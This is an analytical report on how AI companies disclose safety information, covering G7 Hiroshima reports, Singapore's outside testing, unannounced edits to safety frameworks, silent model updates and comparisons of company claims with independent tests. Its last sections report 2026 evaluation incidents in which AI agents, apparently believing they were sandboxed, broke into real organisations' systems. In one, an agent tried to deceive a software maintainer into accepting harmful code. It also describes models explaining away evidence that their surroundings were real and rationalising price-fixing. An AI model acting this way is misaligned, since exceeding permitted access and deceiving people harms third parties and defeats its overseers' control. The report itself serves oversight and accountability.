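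Some of the leading developers had the most to report but gave less detail than their resources allowed, and pointed readers to their own safety frameworks and system cards. About a third of all the organisations relied heavily on links, sometimes instead of giving an answer. A company can change a linked page at any time, so later readers may not see what the company was relying on when it reported.

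These gaps are mostly non-disclosure. A company that omits all its test scores is not selecting the good ones, so the missing scores are weak evidence of selective reporting. But they make misreporting hard to detect, because readers have no figures to compare with other companies' results.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an OECD paper, analyses reports from 20 organisations. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes large technology firms as having more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Consumer companies tend to publish system cards, while companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts. Few organisations have adopted watermarks or similar technical marks for AI-generated content. This last finding is fairly credible, since companies have little reason to understate their use of watermarks.

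The OECD also concludes that "Investment in AI safety is growing", but a single round of unchecked answers can hardly establish a trend. It shows that many companies say they are investing in safety.

### Three reports, read as an outsider

How far a reader can check an answer depends on what the company chose to include. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that trains a language model called PLaMo, provides an example in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Asked about testing before release, the company says it is "considering implementing red team testing" for its language-model products. In its answer on copyright, however, it says it conducts red-teaming tests "as necessary", and in its answer on incidents it says the same about its products in general.

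These answers can all be true, since the company may red-team its other products or may not yet have found it necessary to test its language model. Readers who notice the apparent conflict cannot resolve it, because Preferred Networks discloses test results only when a contract requires it.

The practices of the telecommunications group NTT are similarly hard to establish. In its report of the same title (2025), NTT says it seeks outside red-teaming for language models that the general public uses, but it names no tester and gives no results. It also says it uses blacklists and manual checks to keep material from piracy sites out of the data for "the LLMs [large language models] we provide". A few answers later, it says its systems use existing models, on which it does no additional training. NTT may have had different products in mind, since it also researches small Japanese-language models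 of its own. But it does not disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot check the blacklist claim for any of them.

OpenAI is much more specific. In its report, also under that title (2025), it says that more than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. The link for details leads to the system card, which OpenAI also wrote. Matching figures would show that OpenAI is consistent, but it could have made the same mistake in both documents.

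OpenAI also names two outside testers, METR and Apollo, and says it reported their findings on its o1 model. Readers can look for the testers' own accounts, and either organisation could object if OpenAI had misdescribed its work. Naming a tester takes a company very little effort and makes its answer far easier to check.

The table applies the same test to five other answers.

| Answer | How an outsider could check it | What would remain uncertain |
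|---|---|---|
| Preferred Networks has published information on the training data for its PLaMo 100B model | Open the linked blog post and paper | Whether the account is complete |
| Preferred Networks has had no incidents involving advanced AI | Search the news and ask customers | Incidents that customers missed or kept private |
| NTT has a programme to detect insider threats | Hardly at all | Whether the programme works |
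| NTT will release a transparency report | Look for the report | Whether it is late, since NTT gave no date |
| OpenAI pays people who find security flaws | Visit the linked programme and submit a flaw | How OpenAI treats flaws that would embarrass it |

Both Japanese companies also admitted to gaps. Neither had a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, Preferred Networks was still considering tests for bias, and NTT had not yet published a transparency report. Companies that wanted only to advertise would probably have written more favourable reports. Tokyo College's handbook for participants, published after the first reports, advises companies to be honest about their current situation instead of aiming for perfect compliance.

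### What participants say they gain

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 participants, usually those who had drafted their company's answers. Seven companies were Japanese and four American. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, and the interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves.

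Participants had written for five different audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business customers, the general public and their own staff. That explains some of the variation between reports. A company writing for a customer's engineers will describe its testing procedures, while one writing for shareholders or students looking for jobs will simplify.

Many interviewees saw benefits inside the company, because preparing the report often led departments to coordinate. Participants told the OECD much the same, and some said the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what. Coordination matters for honest reporting because facts about a risk can be scattered across an organization, as they were at NASA before the Challenger accident, and a form that one department can't complete alone may help bring them together. The effect probably varies a lot, though. Some interviewees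 had mostly rearranged information that was already public, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed.

This is weak evidence of better governance. The interviewees were judging an exercise they had carried out themselves, and nobody measured the companies' practices before and after. Bogen and colleagues asked survey participants whether the form had prompted changes to internal policy, but don't report how many said yes.

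The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, which are likely to reach people who already follow AI policy, so awareness in the wider industry is probably lower.

Three of the companies that submitted reports, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon. These ties are a reason to be careful with the study's praise for the framework. Its main criticism, that the answers are vague and hard to verify, is more persuasive because it does not serve the donors' interests.

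### The objection to being scored

In June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting they held with government officials, academics and most of their interviewees. Some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, participants feared that a ranking would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Ema and colleagues came to agree that simple scores could do harm, and they cite Goodhart's law, the idea that people judged by a measure start working to improve the measure instead of what it stands for.

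The worry about honesty is reasonable. A crude scorer would give Preferred Networks nothing for "considering" red-teaming and NTT a point for seeking it, although neither answer shows that a test took place. Preferred Networks could gain the point next year just by choosing a more confident verb.

Bogen and colleagues note that some companies may also resist comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. But companies published a good deal of new information once researchers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index sent them specific questions and scored the answers.

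A reader can also check answers without ranking the companies. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues agree that someone should verify the information, but would prefer that audits take place outside the framework.

### What version 2.0 changed

On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced the open questions with a mix of checkboxes and space for explanation. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is meant to be easier for small companies and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use). It also covers AI agents.

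The OECD's new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has separate boxes for internal and independent third-party red-teaming. A company that ticks the second must say whether a national AI safety institute took part. Companies must also describe who has the authority to release a system and what evidence that person needs. Bogen and colleagues had wanted this kind of detail. But the questions on evaluating risk still concern the methods and metrics a company uses, and a company can answer them all without giving any results.

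Checkboxes make answers easier to compare and harder to keep vague. If a company ticks "Independent third-party red teaming" and has never hired an outside team, its answer is false, whereas the phrase "as necessary" could cover almost anything. But there is no box for "considering", so Preferred Networks would have to leave the relevant box empty, tick it too early or explain itself under "Other".

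*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for Japanese companies thinking of joining, counts 57 organisations that pledged at the launch to use the new version. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports that year, including reports from about 20 of the organisations it had named as pledging and some from organisations it had not named. Ten of the 35 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year, and eight from Japan.

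Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 reported again. Nine did not, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, whose earlier reports were all more than a year old. The rules require a new report at least every 12 months.

### Singapore's tests by outsiders

Companies that use Singapore's AI Verify do not have to publish their reports, so outsiders have no complete set of answers like the OECD's. They can't tell how many companies answer "No" to a process check, or whether companies with poor test results are more likely to keep their reports private. Singapore has published a compendium of use cases, but these were chosen to illustrate how organisations can apply the Model AI Governance Framework, so they reveal little about what companies usually do.

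The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 produced more public information. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the Foundation paired companies that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or about to be, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. The pairs tested what the application did, and the rules excluded exercises that only checked whether a company had followed its procedures.

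The pairs ran the tests between March and May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's news page. Its *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that more than 33 companies and 100 people took part, from nine countries and territories and ten industries. This testing comes much closer to verification than anything in the Hiroshima framework, although a tester's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it (see "Whether outside auditors make reports more accurate").

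One finding from the pilot was that risks depend heavily on the industry, language and culture in which people use an application, among other context, TechNode Global reported. For example, a made-up answer does more damage in a hospital than at a company's internal helpdesk. Another finding was that testers needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to a report on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board. Both findings are useful to other companies testing chatbots, but they don't show how often the applications in the pilot failed.

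The Foundation ran the pilot to develop norms for testing, encourage a market for outside testers and improve its software, not to publish a score for each application. It published 17 case studies. Since every test needed at least two companies, these would cover most or all of the participants, so the Foundation does not seem to have left out whole cases that went badly.

Individual case studies could still leave out bad results. The Foundation describes them as covering testing approaches, industry challenges and ways of dealing with particular risks. A company can contribute a helpful account of how it tested for false answers without revealing how many it found. An outsider would need the tester's full results to know whether anything unfavourable was missing. The pilot is therefore better evidence that companies will allow outside tests than that they will publish the results.

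Singapore has built on the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a starter kit for testing four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. The Foundation has also opened a permanent programme that matches companies with testers, and it now accredits testing firms that show technical competence and sound finances. Accreditation shows customers that a firm is competent, but it does not guarantee any product the firm has tested.

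### What volunteers can show

These numbers are a poor measure of how many companies use the governments' checklists. Only eleven Japanese organisations had published a Hiroshima report by the end of November 2026, but a company can complete the ministries' checklist every year without appearing on any list. The AI Verify Foundation has about 200 member organisations, but an organisation can be a member without having tested anything.

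The Hiroshima reports contain some evidence that companies use the Japanese guidelines. NTT assesses every AI project with its own check sheet, which takes its definitions of risk from the guidelines and the European Union's AI Act. Preferred Networks also uses the guidelines to classify risks, but it is not a typical Japanese company, because it sits on a government committee that studies them.

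Even if every voluntary report is honest, a reader who takes the reports as typical can think an industry is more careful than it is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies test their AI well. If 50 of those 100 publish a report, and only 10 of the other 900 do, 83% of the reports come from companies that test well, though only 10% of all companies do.

The list of absentees suggests that something like this is happening. Meta and Mistral both helped to develop the Hiroshima questionnaire, but neither had published a report by the end of November 2026, although Mistral had pledged to. They also had the two largest falls in the 2025 Transparency Index. Two companies are too few to prove much, and they may have had other reasons for not reporting, such as the cost of answering or rules they already had to follow elsewhere.

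The participating companies' omissions are more informative than their claims. They volunteered, often hoped to impress customers or officials, and could decide how much to write, yet they rarely published a test result. Companies that did not take part are unlikely to disclose more on average, though some may publish results elsewhere.

Sixteen organisations have two reports, so readers can compare what each said in 2025 with what it said in 2026. NTT's 2026 report, for example, should show whether the company has released the transparency report it promised. The move from open questions to tick-boxes makes comparison harder, since an answer may be missing in 2026 only because the OECD no longer asks the question.

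## Changes to safety documents that companies do not announce

Companies rewrite their promises as well as their reports. A developer that has promised not to release a dangerous model can change the promise and then release the model. The release then complies with the developer's own rules, and anyone who compares its conduct with only the current text will find nothing wrong.

Suppose a company called Tern publishes a rule in April that it will not release a chatbot that makes false refund promises in more than 2% of conversations. Its next model makes them in 4%. In May Tern rewrites the rule to require an "acceptable" rate, and in June it releases the model. An auditor who compares the two versions can see that the 2% limit is gone, but this is a silent revision only if Tern's own account of the changes doesn't mention the limit's removal.

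### Tracing 710 commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes this three-way comparison for AI companies' safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version that could be retrieved from the twelve developers that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Only seven had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The study follows 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these companies.

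A commitment here is any statement that the company will do, aims to do or may do something. A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what happens after a bad result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material because it makes the commitment less binding.

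Zhu classified each material change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's account of the revision. The change counted as announced if that reader would know that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if they would know only that something in that area had changed, and silent otherwise.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise | What the company told readers | Result |
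|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a high-risk model | To release one only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | That the rule had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft | To discuss improvements to the framework every six months | To do so at least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting" the timing to fit regulations | Partly announced |
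| Google DeepMind | A danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling as an example | The same threshold without the example | That it had "sharpened" its definitions | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | To continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing | To use outside evaluators at its own discretion | Nothing | Silent |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's account. If S is the number of silent changes, P the number of partly announced changes and M the number of all material changes, the rate has two forms:

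strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M

For example, OpenAI published a trial version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 materially changed 32 of the trial version's 41 commitments and added ten new ones, for a total of 42 material changes. From the twelve items in its changelog, a reader could identify 18 of these changes and get a partial idea of 14 more. The changelog gave no information about the other ten. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the 14 partly disclosed ones, is (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

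OpenAI's changelog included an unflattering change, which was that the company might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. But it omitted a new footnote under which altered copies of a model below the danger threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

### How much companies leave out

Companies had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Zhu counted 392 material changes in those eight, of which 30% were silent under the lenient definition. The strict definition also includes changes for which the company mentioned only the general area, roughly another third, bringing the silent share to 64%. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

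These percentages depend on how the document is divided. Suppose a single sentence promises tests for hacking, fraud and bias, and the company removes it without saying so. A coder who treats the sentence as three commitments will record three unannounced changes. Zhu therefore also counted by section, treating a section as announced if the company had identified any change in it. With this more generous method, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

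The rates also leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Those revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%. In a June 2026 revision, xAI dropped a numerical limit requiring its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new text instead has a general statement about deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

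Companies sometimes replace a safety document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. The old and new files are both labelled version 1.1, so two people could quote different rules from what appears to be the same document.

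### Which changes companies mention

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the existing commitments that companies materially changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and if those are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. The study shows that companies mostly loosen existing commitments when they change them, but it doesn't show that frameworks are weaker overall than they were in 2023.

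Under the strict form, companies also left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. This supports the earlier prediction that companies disclose favourable facts more readily than unfavourable ones.

However, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings disappears under the lenient form, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies were about equally likely to omit either kind of change completely, but they more often described weakenings too vaguely for a reader to identify them. The sample is also small, since only eight revisions contributed the 54 strengthenings, and only two of the 54 came from OpenAI.

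Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. In decoupling, an organisation displays rules that differ from its practice, whereas structural secrecy would produce omissions regardless of direction. The lenient results make Zhu's interpretation less convincing. Zhu also accepts that changelog writers may be keener to talk about their new ideas.

Companies leave most material edits unclear, even though anyone with both versions can find every edit. In the incentive model, p is high but s is low, because an unexplained edit usually breaks no rule. Even the revisions published after California began requiring large developers to justify material changes had a strict rate of 67%, compared with 60% before (see "What happened when California made companies' own safety rules binding").

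### How far to trust the coding

The study's main weakness is that no second person coded the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first round of coding under written rules. Zhu then judged 244 of the 710 rows individually, and later re-examined 249 where new runs of the model had produced different codes. Since two of the eight revisions in the silence figures are Anthropic's, a check by people or by another company's model would be particularly useful.

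Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it, partly announced it or kept silent. Agreement on that question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The line between silent and partly announced also moved during the study. The strict rate is safer to quote because it fell only from 67% to 64% after the re-examination, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

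Weakening a promise may also improve it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or may have simplified the public text while its internal practice stayed the same or became stricter. Anthropic, for example, once promised a full assessment whenever a model had become substantially more capable or had undergone six months of further refinement. It now promises a risk report every three to six months. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but some readers might prefer the regular schedule.

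Timing is not enough to judge a change either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking. The timing resembles Tern's, but OpenAI made the rewrite public, paused work on the model and made additional monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. A reader would have to compare the new rules with the old ones, commitment by commitment, to judge them.

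### From pausing to acting promptly

One of the silent weakenings in Zhu's study concerns a well-known promise in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set out danger levels and the protections each one required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections for that level were ready.

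Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve temporary measures if these gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic could therefore continue if it judged the temporary measures good enough, whereas the first version would have required it to stop. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

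Version 2.2 kept part of the promise to pause, since it still required Anthropic to pause training if its security was inadequate for the model. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, weakened the promise further. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. The company explained at length why it was loosening the commitment this time, but neither version's announcement disclosed the earlier, smaller retreat from pausing.

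### Revisions that show every change

Anthropic is also the only company in the study to have published redlines, copies of a document with every insertion and deletion marked. The version list on Anthropic's website, last updated in December 2026, has a redline beside each of versions 3.1 to 3.4. Anthropic had earlier published one for version 2.2, so five of its eight revisions have redlines.

Zhu counts a redlined revision as having no silent changes, since readers can see every edit. To test this, Zhu traced the 61 commitments from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Readers who relied on Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed one of the five and learned only part of another. But readers of a redline must still work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the policy. Anthropic never said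 whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened it.

Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It wrote more than 14,000 words about that version, but a reader could identify just 28 of the 86 material changes from them. Google DeepMind's account of its latest revision is only 358 words long, and a reader could identify 14 of the 27 material changes from it. A long explanation can evidently justify the general direction of a revision while omitting most of the details. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish changelogs that explain the reasons for changes, while Zhu would require a list of each material change and its direction. The two proposals would work best together, since a reader needs to know what changed before judging the reasons for it.

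Readers also need the old versions of a document to check what a company has changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, so anyone can compare a goal with the result. But Zhu found that for its separate compliance framework, Anthropic had published a list of changes and withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers had no way to check the list.

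### Is the tested model the one people use?

A company can also change a model without updating the documents that describe it, as Tern did when its engineers replaced a model that another team had already assessed. After such a change, even an accurate test report describes a system that customers no longer use.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects how a deployed system behaves, made without a public notice that ties it to a particular version and date. The company may have retrained the model, rewritten the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, or altered the software that filters its answers or decides which model handles a request. The product name may stay the same. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

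To match a safety report to the system users receive, an outsider needs the exact name of the version tested and some way to confirm that the system offered under that name is the one in the report. Developers can provide the name by releasing a snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier that customers can continue to request.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for this evidence at nine companies that offer their own models to other businesses: AI21, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, safety tests and notice before a model is withdrawn. The individual answers are more informative than the total scores, which ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

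| What an outsider could find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Changelog entries about the behaviour of existing models | 3 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one tested | 0 |

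Most of the companies publish safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to match those tests to the system in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has detailed scores for two models, called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who ran the same tests and got worse results couldn't tell whether OpenAI had overstated the model's safety or tested a different version.

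Anthropic is the only company that names the model snapshot it tested. It reports that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest figures is probably cautious, but they don't describe the product customers use. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the model answering them is the snapshot it named.

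The result is evidence of non-disclosure, but it doesn't show that any company tested one model and sold another. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score but did not rescore the companies. The count of three changelog entries about behaviour is also slightly uncertain, because the paper gives four in one place.

Even so, companies recorded new models and price changes much more reliably than changes in how existing models behave. This fits the prediction about favourable facts, though a launch is also easier to write about than a small adjustment. *Silent Updates* and *Silent Revision* both found many omissions, but neither can test the prediction that omissions outnumber falsehoods, because they lacked the inside information needed to find false statements.

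Better identification of model versions is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven companies that host models made by others. One of them, Replicate, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so the code changes if the contents do. A tester can record the code and later request exactly the same version. But hosts can also add their own layers to a model. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can behave differently on the two services.

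Outsiders can detect some changes without the company's help. Many services can return the probabilities a model assigned to possible next words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues showed that a user can detect a change as small as a single step of additional training by sending the same prompt repeatedly and comparing these probabilities over time. They also found that hardly any outsiders monitor models this way. The method can't show whether a change made the model more dangerous, and even a user who starts on launch day can't tell whether the first version was the one described in the safety report.

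A business that depends on a model can repeat its own safety tests before accepting an update, as Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) recommend in *Test Before You Deploy*. A shop using Tern's chatbot could rerun its 500 refund conversations and refuse any version that did worse. Publishing the results may be harder, because six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive uses in ways that could cover it. One of the six is Cohere, which had the second-highest openness score, after OpenAI.

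## Company risk reports compared with outside tests and later incidents

The two most direct ways to learn whether a risk report matches reality are to compare it with outside test results and to compare what the company said about a risk with what later happened. For example, a shop that repeats its refund conversations on each new version of Tern's chatbot also gets a figure it can compare with Tern's.

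Both comparisons are easy to misread. Suppose Tern reports 4 false promises in 100 conversations and the shop counts 8. A chatbot that fails 8% of the time would produce 4 or fewer failures in about one in eleven tests of that size, so Tern may have been lucky. Tern and the shop may also have tested different versions, asked different questions or given the chatbot different amounts of computing power. Later incidents are even harder to interpret. If Tern puts the chance of a serious data leak at 5% a year and one happens that year, the estimate may still have been good.

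### The same mathematics test, run twice

An early case concerned a model's ability rather than its danger. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had built the set with funding from OpenAI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

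OpenAI staff explained that they had adjusted the released model to be faster, cheaper and more useful for everyday work, while the December result came from a setup with more computing power. Epoch AI added that it had used a newer, larger set of problems. OpenAI had also reported a lower score in December, close to Epoch AI's, but led its announcement with the higher one. The 25% score was therefore probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but misleading to customers who expected to be able to buy that system.

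A gap between test scores matters more when the test measures a dangerous ability. If a model solves 25% of a set of hacking tasks with plenty of computing power but only 10% with little, a company that reports only the 10% is giving a true result but understating what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

Companies and outside evaluators rarely report results for the same model on the same test, partly because only one of the nine companies in the *Silent Updates* study names the exact model version behind its safety results. Government institutes and private evaluators therefore often check a company's general claim instead of repeating its test.

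### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger of Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding software flaws and exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model continued an existing trend on capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The model did significantly better than earlier models on simulated attacks with many steps. But AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Tom Quinn of the technology site Digit.

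Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined the results of about fifteen public tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These results support half of Anthropic's claim fairly well.

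The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

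Some of the public argument came from confusion over which version of Mythos Preview was being compared. Several early comparisons used a preliminary version, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. Critics who saw little difference between the two companies' models were right about the preliminary version, which was the one they had figures for.

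Epoch AI's review is also less independent than it looks, because Epoch AI collected existing scores and did not run the tests itself. Many of the scores came from AISI and public leaderboards, but others came from the developers. One was Anthropic's finding that the model had exploited every flaw in a test Anthropic had built. That score is weak evidence for a reader who distrusts Anthropic.

A company can misreport a risk by overstating it as well as by understating it. A frightening result can impress investors, and it may help persuade a government to adopt rules that a large company can afford more easily than its smaller competitors. False warnings harm people who spend money preparing for the wrong danger and anyone who ignores the next warning. Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' abilities were not just "hype". Wiblin, a podcast host, made an alarmed video about the model days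 after its announcement, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he later put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so the lack of a catastrophe after April could mean that the warning was exaggerated or that the restriction worked.

### Break-ins during tests

Evidence on later incidents comes mainly from the tests. In 2026, models from four companies entered real organisations' computer systems while developers or outside testers were measuring how well the models could hack. Most of these tests were supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from outside systems.

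Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the first victim to go public, announcing on 16 July that it had found an AI agent in its systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its own tests, and on 20 July it found that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

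That announcement prompted Anthropic to review its test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company says it checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

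Anthropic had used test environments from Irregular, a firm that also worked for Anthropic's competitors. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's announcement of a similar case on 5 August. Meta did not name the model, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) cites a report in The Information that it was Muse Spark 1.1.

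Google's cases became public last. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal published the story.

The British case was different because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

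Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. If each run used one model, it also accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent and some had a faulty prompt. Some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind, and in several runs the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

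| Models | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public | What the developer had already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model | 9–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | The main model was never meant for release, so there was no launch for a system card to accompany |
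| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, in a review of old tests on 23–24 July | 30 July | System cards describing milder forms of the same behaviour |
| Anthropic: an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August, while preparing records for an outside investigator | 9 September | The examples Anthropic cites are from later system cards |
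| Meta: reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Before August 2026 | Irregular says the laboratories concerned learned of the fault in late July | 5 August | A score of 0% for Muse Spark on a test of complete cyberattacks |
| Google: Gemini | May 2026 | As for Meta | 18 September | A score of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same test |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security team, on 28 July | 4 August | For Mythos 5, as in the first Anthropic row |

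The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because all three companies used the same testing firm, Irregular, and the cases resulted from the same kind of mistake. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards. Hiring an outside firm to run a test can evidently create risks as well as reveal them.

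### What readers could have known beforehand

Anthropic's system cards gave careful readers some warning of the break-ins. Anthropic's September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, traces the break-ins to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company says it had described milder forms of both. One card, for example, describes how Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

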